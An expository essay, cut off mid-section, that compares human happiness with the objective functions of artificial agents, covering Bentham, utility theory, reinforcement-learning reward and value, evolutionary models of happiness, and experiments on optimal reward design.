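# How far human happiness resembles the objective function of an artificial agent

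## What is being compared: happiness, values, reward and utility

An artificial agent is a computer system that acts in a real or simulated environment. Its designers usually build or train it to score well on an objective function, which is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. A chess program's rule might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have often compared human happiness with such a rule, treating the person as the agent and happiness as the score.

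People draw opposite conclusions from comparing human happiness to an artificial agent's objective function. Some reason that humans keep seeking happiness however much else about them changes, so an artificial agent could likewise keep the objective its designers gave it. Others reason that people change what they care about as they grow up, learn and reflect, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would do the same. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "happiness", "utility" and "value" each have several meanings, and the two sides do not always use the same ones.

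### Bentham's sum of pleasures

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made an early version of this comparison in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The first chapter opens with the claim that pain and pleasure are humanity's "two sovereign masters", which determine both what people ought to do and what they will do.

Bentham then proposed a way to add up pleasures and pains. For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. An act also has fecundity, the chance that its pleasures lead to more pleasures, and purity, the chance that they do not lead to pains. The act's tendency for that person is the total of the pleasures minus the total of the pains. Adding these balances for everyone the act affects gives its overall tendency. Bentham treated this calculation as a standard that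 real reasoning could approach more or less closely, and did not expect anyone to work through it before every decision.

Bentham's method of judging acts by their balance of pleasure over pain is in effect an objective function, with a higher balance being better. But he also defined utility as whatever tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and held that for these purposes they were all the same thing. Later writers have mostly treated them as distinct.

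### Utility as a measure of preference

Economists kept Bentham's word "utility" but gradually changed its meaning. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the old meaning "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain that an outcome brings, and the modern meaning "decision utility", the weight that an outcome carries in a person's choices. Decision theory uses the word in a sense close to the modern one. A utility function in decision theory assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number.

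The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the person a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they have no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

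These numbers now rank gambles the person has never considered. Take two lotteries:

- an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5;
- an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam, with expected utility 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

The person should prefer the gamble on Bangkok. If Bangkok had been assigned 0.25, the order of the three cities would be the same, but this gamble would score only 0.2 and the person should prefer the even chance of Cardiff. The choice therefore depends on the distances between the numbers as well as their order. Changing the zero and the unit does not affect it. If every number is multiplied by 4 and then increased by 1, the even chance of Cardiff scores 3 and the gamble on Bangkok still scores higher, at 3.4.

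These numbers don't measure feelings, so two people can share all of them even if one longs for Cardiff and the other just dislikes it less than the alternatives. A utility function can also represent unselfish preferences. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the same encyclopedia, notes that a person may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer to die so that a child can live.

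### Reward, return and value in a maze

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto lay out its vocabulary in the standard textbook, mostly in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and sends back a single number, the reward. The return is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones discounted:

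$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 a far-off reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the average return the agent would get by starting there and following its policy. Agents have to estimate these averages from experience, and most people in the field use "value function" to mean the learned estimate. The training objective is the quantity that the training procedure is designed to increase by changing the agent.

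The example of a robot in a maze shows that these are different things. Suppose a designer wants the robot to leave the maze quickly, and sets a reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot starts at a junction. Half the time it goes straight to the exit in three moves, and half the time it wanders and takes ten.

- The reward for its next move is 0 either way.
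- The return is 0.81 on a direct run (0.9²) and about 0.39 on a wandering one (0.9⁹).
- The value of the junction is the average of the two, about 0.60.
- The training objective is the expected return from the start. It also stands at 0.60, and training could push it up to 0.81.

The value and the training objective are the same number here, but the robot's program uses the value estimate to pick a path, while the training procedure uses the objective to change the program.

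The designer's goal is also distinct from the agent's reward. Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and nothing otherwise. If $\gamma$ is 1, so that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every run that ends in escape returns exactly 1, whether it took three moves or three thousand. Sutton and Barto pose this as an exercise in which the student must explain why the robot shows no improvement. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly but didn't include speed in the reward. The common choice in such tasks is a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

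A state's value can also be higher or lower than its immediate reward. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random around a small grid and loses a point each time it bumps into the edge. One square gives 10 points immediately but has a value of only 8.8, because the agent then lands next to an edge that it will probably hit. Another gives 5 points and has a value of 5.3, because the agent lands in a better place.

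Chatbots have no simple measure of success, such as reaching the exit of a maze, so their developers often build a substitute. People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective is therefore a prediction of what people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a difficulty in reducing many individuals' desires to one function.

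### Kinds of happiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, happiness is a life that goes well for the person living it, so calling a life happy is a value judgement. In the second, happiness is a state of mind, like depression or calm. Comparing happiness with reward requires the second sense, because something in the person has to correspond to the reward signal.

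Philosophers disagree about which state of mind happiness is. Hedonists identify it with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, moment by moment. Others identify it with life satisfaction, a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole, and still others with a person's overall emotional condition. These can differ even in ordinary cases. An artist may suffer constantly and still affirm her life without reservation. A deeply distressed person may keep so busy that most moments are pleasant. A cancer patient may believe that things have got worse since the diagnosis but be more satisfied with life because she now looks at it differently. Anyone who claims that happiness changed or stayed level therefore has to say which of these they measured.

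A desire is a pull towards some outcome, and getting the outcome may or may not please. A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake, whether or not those things bring pleasure. For example, parents may plan for their children's welfare after their own deaths, though they will never enjoy the result. In wireheading, by contrast, someone gets pleasure by stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. The word originally referred to using electrodes, but is now used more loosely for drugs as well. An AI safety textbook's section on *Happiness* uses wireheading to show that a person could be extremely happy without achieving any goal. Most people dislike the idea, which is some evidence that they value more than pleasure.

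The utility people feel (experienced utility) can differ from the utility their choices reveal (decision utility). Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility but very unequal experienced utility.

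Healthy people show a milder form of this. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. They weren't told about the warming. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus some extra. That included 17 of the 21 people whose reported pain clearly fell towards the end. In a repeat with 37 new people, 65% chose the longer trial. The proposed explanation is that people choose by the discomfort they remember, which is roughly the average of the worst moment and the last one and depends little on duration.

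These were short episodes in which the subjects had nothing to do but endure them, and people who compare the two trials on paper almost always pick the shorter one. Still, the result shows that a utility function inferred from someone's choices need not reflect how that person feels.

### Three versions of the comparison

With the terms apart, the claim that happiness resembles an objective function turns out to be at least three claims.

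**Happiness corresponds to reward.** In the introduction to their textbook, Sutton and Barto suggest that rewards are somewhat like pleasure and pain, and that values are like a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are with a situation. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) draws a similar parallel with Bentham's ethics, in which pleasure is the signal people use to judge what to do.

But pleasure and happiness may correspond to different quantities in an artificial agent. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), Daswani and Leike match pleasure with reward, and happiness with how much better things turn out than the agent expected. This is close to reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. In the maze, the robot at the junction expects 0.60. When its first move puts it on the direct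 route, its expectation rises to 0.81, so its "happiness" is +0.21 although its reward is 0. A robot that had learned to go straight every time would expect 0.81 and get it, so on this definition it would have no happiness.

It is also unclear what in a person would correspond to the agent. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. But a person's brain has to produce its own reward signals. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* describes one solution, proposed by Barto, in which the agent is a sort of homunculus inside the mind and the rest of the brain is part of its environment.

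One version of the comparison is that **a person's values correspond to a utility function**. It concerns what people prefer and care about, and could be true even if pleasure played no part in their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this view as a common assumption among AI researchers and disputes it. A separate literature examines whether people have utility functions at all.

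The values version and the reward version are easy to confuse because of the "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning, which is that any goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports the exact conditions under which this is true. A standard reward function can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms behind expected utility, plus a fifth about timing. One of the four, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options, even a walk on the beach against eating breakfast.

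**Evolution corresponds to the designer.** In this version, reproductive success resembles an engineer's objective, and human beings are the product. Sutton and Barto describe "evolutionary methods" that work this way. These methods run many fixed policies, keep those that collect the most reward, copy them with random variations, and repeat. No individual policy has to learn. Happiness is only something that selection may have built into people because it helped them reproduce. Kahneman and colleagues say that selection raises fitness and need not produce creatures that maximise pleasure over time.

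An argument that works for one version can fail for another. Suppose a writer argues that objectives change because someone who disliked opera at twenty loves it at forty. On the reward version, this proves little, since the person sought pleasure at both ages and only found it in a new place. On the values version, it looks like a real change, because the person used to prefer an evening at home to an evening at the opera and now prefers the opera. (A defender of fixed utility can reply that the person always valued "an evening I enjoy", but then has to say why that is the right description of the outcome.) On the evolution version, the case shows only that selection produced an animal able to acquire tastes, while what selection favours has stayed the same.

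Evidence about people can also inform what we expect of artificial agents. If people care about much besides reproduction, that suggests an agent may never fully acquire its designer's aim. It does not show that an agent which had acquired the aim would later drop it.

Those who find stability in the comparison and those who find change disagree on three questions. The first is whether happiness works like reward, so that people learn from it and act to get more of it. The second is how much human happiness and human values change over a life, and whether they change together. The third is whether an objective that designers give to an artificial agent stays fixed once the agent can learn and can reason about its own goals.

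## The view that evolution built happiness as a reward signal

Evolutionary economists have made the most detailed case that happiness works like reward. They argue that people differ in what makes them happy and act partly on those feelings, and that the people whose feelings led them to have more surviving children passed the tendency on. On this account, natural selection shaped happiness over many generations, much as an engineer adjusts a reward function until the agent performs well. Burnham and Phelan (2023) put the view as strongly as anyone in *Biological welfare economics*, arguing that natural selection shaped every human emotion solely for its effect on behaviour, and so on reproductive success relative to others.

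Stated so generally, the view would fit almost any facts about happiness. Its support comes from mathematical models that derive particular features of happiness from a few assumptions about the brain. In these models, a competent designer would make people get used to good fortune and mind when their neighbours do better, even though both features look like defects.

### Happiness as pay for a forager

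Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, borrowed a standard problem from economics. A principal, such as an employer, wants a job done but lacks the local knowledge to direct the work, and has to choose a pay scheme for the agent who does it. Rayo and Becker cast evolution as the principal, a person as the agent and happiness as the pay. They mean this as a metaphor for a process in which, among people with different happiness functions, the functions that lead to better results spread.

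The agent is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She sees the state of her surroundings, $s$, including where the fruit and the dangers are. She picks an action $x$, such as walking in a particular direction, and returns with an amount of fruit $y$ that depends partly on luck. Rayo and Becker call $y$ output, and it stands for any tangible success that helped people reproduce in the ancestral environment, presumably including wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

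Genes can't hold instructions for every arrangement of trees and predators, so selection can't fix the right action $x$ in advance. It can favour people who enjoy having fruit and work out for themselves how to get it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, use the same division of knowledge to explain why people care about food for its own sake and not only about having children. A long evolutionary history established that food is good, but only the individual knows where today's food is.

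The happiness function $V(y)$ gives the happiness that each amount of fruit brings. The forager compares actions by the happiness she can expect from them:

$$E[V \mid x, s] = \int V(y)\, f(y \mid x, s)\, dy$$

Here $f(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability density of output $y$, given her action $x$ and the state $s$ of her surroundings. In Kahneman's terms, $V(y)$ is experienced utility and $E[V \mid x, s]$ is decision utility.

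If she could compare expectations with perfect precision, almost any happiness function would do. As long as more fruit never brings less happiness, and sometimes brings more, the best action would come out on top. Rayo and Becker therefore add two limits:

- **Happiness has a floor and a ceiling.** A finite brain can produce only so strong a sensation. We can set the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1.
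- **Small differences are imperceptible.** If the expected happiness of two actions differs by no more than some small amount $\varepsilon$, she can't rank them.

Every action within $\varepsilon$ of the best now feels as good as the best, and she picks among them at random.

The two limits do harm only in combination. If happiness had no floor or ceiling, selection could make it so steep that even one extra fruit produced an unmistakable difference. Without $\varepsilon$, she would notice any difference, however tiny, so squeezing the whole scale between 0 and 1 would lose nothing. With both limits, she has only one unit of happiness to spread over all possible outcomes, so if happiness rises steeply over one range, it has to be flatter elsewhere.

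### Why the best function is a step

Rayo and Becker assume that output equals the average for the chosen action plus random noise, and that the noise has a single-peaked distribution, such as the normal curve. The actions then differ only in their average output, so we can rank them by an efficiency score $\varphi$, from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best.

The forager does well if few actions feel as good as the best one. Under the best possible happiness function, let $\varphi^*$ be the least efficient action that she still confuses with the best. This function must make the gap in expected happiness between the best action and $\varphi^*$ as wide as it can be. If some other function made the gap wider, the gap would exceed $\varepsilon$, and she would notice that $\varphi^*$ was inferior. That other function would then be the better one, which contradicts the assumption.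 So the best $V$ maximises

$$\int V(y)\,\big[f(y \mid 1) - f(y \mid \varphi^*)\big]\,dy$$

We can choose $V$ separately for each amount of fruit. Where the bracket is positive, that amount is more likely to follow from the best action than from $\varphi^*$, so $V(y)$ should be as high as possible, which is 1. Where the bracket is negative, $V(y)$ should be 0. The two curves have the same shape and cross only once, so happiness is 0 below the crossing and 1 above it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\varphi^*$ gets closer to the best action, and the crossing moves towards the best action's average output. In the limit,

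$$V(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \ge E[y \mid \varphi = 1] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The step is the model's reference point. It resembles a bonus that a firm pays only to staff who reach a target, where the target is the average result of the best effort.

A numerical example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the best action yields 10 units of fruit on average, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

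If the forager's happiness rises in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 units, each unit adds 0.01. An action that averages 5 units then falls only 0.05 short of the best action, which averages 10, and she can't tell the two apart. If the line instead rises from 0 at 5 units to 1 at 15, each unit adds 0.1, and she can tell actions apart once their averages differ by about half a unit.

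With a step at 10, expected happiness is simply the probability of getting at least 10 units. This is 50% for the best action. For an action that averages 9.75 it is 45%, because 10 is then an eighth of a standard deviation above the average. The step therefore separates actions down to about 0.25 units, twenty times finer than the first line. (For an $\varepsilon$ of exactly 0.05, the ideal step is at about 9.87, but the improvement is too small to matter.)

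### Why the step has to move

Suppose the rains are good and the best action averages 20 units. If the step stays at 10, the best action exceeds it almost every time, so its expected happiness is almost exactly 1. But an action that averages 13.3 exceeds it 95% of the time, so any action averaging above about 13.3 feels equally good, and the forager would be content with two-thirds of what she could have.

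A drought causes the opposite problem. If the best action averages only 5 units, its chance of reaching 10 is below 1%, and the chance for every worse action is within $\varepsilon$ of that. She would therefore have no reason to prefer a good plan to a useless one. In both cases, moving the step to the new best average restores the precision of 0.25 units.

The reference point should therefore follow the output that a person can expect if she acts well, given whatever information helps to predict it. Rayo and Becker write this as

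$$\hat{y}_t = E[y_t \mid \varphi_t = 1, \Omega_t]$$

where $\Omega_t$ is the information available in period $t$, such as the weather. They then work out what the formula implies in different environments.

**Habituation** follows when conditions persist. If today's conditions are yesterday's plus a new random change, yesterday's output is the best predictor of today's. It therefore becomes the reference point, and the forager is happy only if she beats it. Other patterns of persistence make the reference point a weighted average of past outputs, so she adapts more slowly. For example, if the last two days count equally, a permanent rise from 10 units to 20 leaves the reference point at 10 on the first day, then moves it to 15 on the second and 20 on the third.

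In the model, the agent always chooses well, so any difference between her output and her reference point is due entirely to luck. Her average happiness is the same in every period, however much fruit she has come to expect, and each windfall pleases her only briefly. How far real people adapt is an empirical question.

If happiness evolved as a reward signal, it should depend on comparison with peers when people share the same conditions. If a forager brings home 8 units of food while others average 5, she probably chose well in a bad season. If the others average 15, she probably chose badly. Subtracting the group's average removes the effect of the shared weather and so gives a clearer measure of her choice. Firms pay staff by relative performance for the same reason. In this model, the forager gains nothing from being ahead of her neighbours, and their results matter only as information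 about how well she chose.

When both conditions hold, the simplest version of the reference point is

$$\hat{y}_t = y_{t-1} + (\bar{y}_t - \bar{y}_{t-1})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the group's average. A person is happy if her output has improved by more than everyone else's. Suppose her output stays at 10 while her neighbours' average jumps from 10 to 15 and remains there. Her reference point rises to 15 and she is unhappy. One period later the neighbours' average is no longer changing, so her reference point falls back to 10 and the unhappiness goes away.

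Rayo and Becker built the model to explain two things economists already knew, that people adapt to their own income and that they compare themselves with others. The model's most distinctive prediction is that people also get used to other people's success. A neighbour who has always been richer should bother them less than one who has just overtaken them.

### Smoother curves and mistaken forecasts

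Happiness varies by degree, and Rayo and Becker treat the step function as the extreme case of a smoother curve. In an appendix, they suppose that strong feelings in either direction strain the body. The best happiness function is then often S-shaped, steepest at the reference point and flatter on either side. The faster the strain grows for extreme feelings, relative to mild ones, the closer the curve comes to a step.

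Other models reach similar results from different starting points. Netzer's *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009) finds that utility should rise steeply wherever people choose often and mistakes do them a lot of harm. It also derives S-shaped utility curves that adjust to the environment. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino's *Adaptive utility* (2023) proposes a simple mechanism that adjusts utility in real time to any distribution of rewards. This mechanism also produces the "hedonic treadmill", in which people chase improvements that soon stop pleasing them.

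If success today raises tomorrow's reference point, a person who understood this might hold back now to enjoy easier targets later. Rayo and Becker offer two answers to this problem. One is that people don't foresee the adjustment, which fits evidence that they underestimate how far they will adapt. The other is that the reference point may be a forecast based on conditions rather than a record of past results, in which case holding back would not lower it.

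*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) develops the first answer. In its model, a person makes two choices in sequence, and the result of the first affects which second choice is best. Selection favours a happiness function that readjusts between the two. If people foresaw the readjustment, it would distort their first choice, so selection also favours people who do not foresee it. Robson and Samuelson give the example of people who expect to be much happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else.

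The parallel with a reinforcement learning agent is less exact here. Further experience normally corrects the agent's value function, whereas in Robson and Samuelson's model, people's estimates of their future happiness are consistently wrong in one direction, and correcting them would lead to worse choices.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's criterion

Computer scientists have studied the designer's side of the problem directly, by searching for the reward functions that produce the most successful agents. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep two scores apart. A fitness function $F$ judges an agent's whole life from outside and stands for reproductive success. A reward function $r$ supplies the numbers that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

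$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

The formula compares candidate reward functions for a particular learning agent $A$. The agent is given a candidate $r$ and spends its lifetime learning in an environment $M$ drawn from a range of environments $P$. $F$ scores the resulting history $h$, and these scores are averaged over many environments. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score. One of the candidates rewards fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that. The experiments test whether it can do better.

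In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04.

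Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger difference. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't see until it reaches it. Each time the bird eats, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its route with a learned model of the world that treats its current observation as all it needs to know, so it can't use the fact that it has just searched a corridor. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the average number of worms eaten was:

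- 1.1 with a reward only for eating;
- 60.5 with no reward at all, so that the bird moved at random;
- 408.7 with the best reward found, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept returning to places where it had once found food. With the best reward, it searched the corridors systematically, which looks much like curiosity.

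In a third experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function still penalized hunger slightly less when the agent opened a box. The agent therefore "played" with the boxes and learned how to move between them, so it was ready when food appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made play and exploration enjoyable for similar reasons.

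The best reward differs from fitness because the agent has limitations. If the bird could remember which corridors it had searched, or if agents lived long enough in a stable world to learn everything relevant, rewarding fitness directly would work well. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants. People don't understand it that well, so it helps that they also care about eating and sex. Samuelson and Swinkels give the simpler example of moths, which seem to prefer flying towards light, presumably because they can't work out the benefits of meeting the other moths there.

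These results qualify Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should express what the designer wants done and not how to do it. Singh and colleagues think the advice is still good for people who write reward functions by hand, because they often guess wrong about which steps are useful. Singh and colleagues instead found their rewards by searching through thousands of candidates and scoring each one with the true fitness function.

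A good designer would often give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal, so the gap between what people enjoy and what helps them reproduce doesn't show that happiness is unlike a designed reward. The evidence against the view would be stronger if human pleasures had no connection with anything that once improved survival or reproduction.

### Agents that learn faster and are less happy

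Singh and colleagues mostly searched among rewards for being in particular states, such as hungry or thirsty. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same framework to test rewards that depend on expectations and comparisons, the two things that move the reference point in Rayo and Becker's model. Their agents learn from a reward with three parts:

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

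The first part is $r$, the reward from the task itself. The second compares $r$ with $Q(s,a)$, the agent's current estimate of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This comparison is close to reward prediction error but leaves out what the agent expects to happen next. The third compares $r$ with an aspiration level $\rho$, which the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the weights together with many aspiration levels, and judged each agent only by the total task reward it collected.

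The main environment is a grid with walls, some harmful squares and one square that holds food worth 1 point per step. In the easiest version the agent can stay at the food once it finds it. In others, the agent jumps to a random square after eating, the food moves every 1,250 steps, or the grid is much larger. The table gives the average total task reward over 100 environments for the best agent of each kind.

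| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, agent jumps after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, agent jumps after eating | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps an agent because it makes the agent explore. Dubey and colleagues show this with a row of four squares, where the last square has food and the aspiration level is 0.95. An agent that learns only from the task reward gets 0 on each empty square, so it doesn't learn to prefer new squares to ones it has visited. The comparing agent gets −0.95 on each empty square. It soon rates the squares it has visited below the ones it hasn't, and moves on until it reaches the food, where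 it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

Low satisfaction also helps when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 1 point per step at the food comes to value that square at 100. After the food has gone, it keeps waiting at the empty square because its estimate falls slowly. The comparing agent values the square at only 5. An agent that uses both expectation and comparison values it at 1.04, and by then it is so used to the food that it gets only about 0.01 per step for being there. When the food disappears, its reward drops to about −2, and it leaves sooner than the others.

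Dubey and colleagues treat the agent's momentary happiness as the reward $f$ that it learns from, which they acknowledge is a simplification. By that measure, the successful agents are often unhappy. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines, the best of which pays 1 point on average. The best fixed aspiration level was 3.5, so even an agent that always picked the right machine would have an average happiness of −2.5. But the comparing agent earned 4,649 points over its life, while the agent that learned from the task reward alone earned 4,384.

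A low aspiration level was worse, because an agent with a level of −0.1 gets a small positive reward on every empty square of the grid and will probably never find the food. The agents that collected the most task reward tended to be moderately unhappy, while very happy and very unhappy agents both did badly.

The same design can also fail:

- **Avoiding the food.** On a large grid where eating sends the agent back to the start, the comparing agent visits the starting squares so often that it comes to rate them very low. It then begins to avoid the food, because eating takes it back there. In one run it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding the expectation term prevented this, and lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.
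- **Too many similar options.** When all ten slot machines paid nearly the same, the comparing agents earned no more than the agent that learned from the task reward alone (about 4,790 points each). They were less happy and got nothing for it.
- **Aspirations that never stop rising.** When the payouts kept changing, the best strategy raised the aspiration level a little at every step, from 1.5 to about 26.5 by the end. This agent earned the most, 34,609 points against 32,220 for the task-reward agent. That is about 7 points per choice, far below what it had come to aspire to, and its happiness kept falling.

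These gains are measured against a fairly simple learner, which explores mainly by acting at random now and then. In the slot-machine task with stable and clearly different payouts, a standard algorithm that deliberately tries less-tested machines earned 4,876 points, more than any of the agents that made comparisons. Comparison is one useful way to make a simple learner explore, but a better learner might not need it. Comparison did have an advantage after the payouts suddenly changed, which the standard algorithm does not handle well.

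### What moves and what stays the same

In Rayo and Becker's model, a well-designed happiness function, which determines how happy each outcome makes a person, changes with her circumstances. The same 10 units of fruit should delight her in a poor year and disappoint her in a good one. This complicates the argument that people always seek happiness and that an artificial agent could likewise keep a fixed objective. If the objective is the happiness function, then people's objective changes all the time, as it is designed to.

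The rule that sets the reference point does stay fixed in the model. One could say that the person's constant objective is to do better than she had reason to expect. But that objective doesn't favour any particular state of the world, since any level of success becomes ordinary once she expects it. This gives little encouragement to a designer who wants an agent to preserve a specific outcome.

The model also doesn't support the opposite argument, that people revise their goals and so an intelligent agent would too. The forager who no longer enjoys 10 units has the same preferences between amounts of fruit as before. She still prefers more to less in every period, and the moving step in her happiness helps her choose the action that gets the most.

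This separation is not always complete in Dubey and colleagues' agents. Raising the aspiration level subtracts the same amount from every reward. In a task with no end point, that leaves the best long-run behaviour unchanged and affects only how the agent learns and how happy it is. Once learning settles, however, the expectation term makes the agent behave as if its discount factor were $\gamma/(1 + w_2)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_2 = 1$, this is about 0.5, so a reward two steps away counts for only about a quarter as much as an immediate one. An agent that gets used to things in this way also becomes more short-sighted and may prefer different actions.

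### Limits of the models

Rayo and Becker make their argument about hunter-gatherers and say it applies to people today only so far as the old adaptations remain. A reference point that served a forager well may work badly for someone choosing among hundreds of similar products, as the slot-machine agents with nearly equal options suggest. But Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, trace the brain's system for representing utility back to well before hunting and gathering. A mechanism that old, which adjusts to whatever rewards are available, might suit modern life better than a fixed taste for sugar does.

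The model also reduces every kind of success to one number, $y$, and every feeling to another, $V$. It can't be used to work out how much friendship a given amount of health is worth, or to explain why people might adapt to some things faster than others, which Rayo and Becker leave for later work. Balancing several goods may be the harder design problem. The hungry-and-thirsty experiment had only two goods, and a slightly wrong penalty for thirst lost much of the benefit.

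The forager always acts on expected happiness, so the model assumes that people pursue what they expect to enjoy. Dubey and colleagues make a similar simplification and note that it blurs a distinction neuroscientists draw between liking and wanting. If people can want something without liking it, the signal that drives their behaviour may not be the one they feel as happiness.

All of these models treat evolution as if it found the best design. Rayo and Becker study only the end point of selection in a fixed environment, and point out that a process of small random changes can get stuck at a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. (This can't happen in their own model, where only one design is better than its neighbours.) Robson and Samuelson say that evolution does not literally solve a maximisation problem. They argue that the best type will still take over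 if mutation produces enough variety and each type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the others are. The second condition is a strong assumption for a social species whose members compete for mates and status.

The simulations depend even more on a designer. Dubey and colleagues chose the three parts of the reward themselves, and they set each agent's aspiration level by searching for the one that worked best. Their results show that habituation and comparison can be useful to a learner, but not that selection produced them for that reason. Rayo and Becker attribute the same two traits to the brain's limited range and precision, limits the simulated agents don't have. Both explanations could be true, but evidence that people adapt and compare doesn't favor either one.

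## The view that values are learned under reward and differ from it

Some AI researchers think that reward shapes what people and trained machines come to want, but that they may end up wanting things that accompanied reward during learning rather than the reward itself. For example, a girl who learned to care about jokes because her family laughed at them may grow up to love comedy and keep writing it when nobody laughs. These researchers think people and trained machines are unlike Rayo and Becker's forager, who acts to get the happiness she expects, and Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents, which act on estimates of the reward to come.

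On this view, whatever in the brain corresponds to reward shapes a person's values through training. The claim that people always seek happiness would then describe their behavior poorly, and it would be a poor reason to expect an artificial agent to keep seeking whatever its designers reward.

### What a reward does to the learner

The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It concerns a common family of training methods called policy gradient methods, which developers also use on chatbots. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the simplest of these methods changes the agent as follows:

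$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the agent's neural network, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A positive return reinforces the action, making it more likely in similar situations, and a larger return reinforces it more strongly. The formula doesn't require the agent to predict the return or aim at it.

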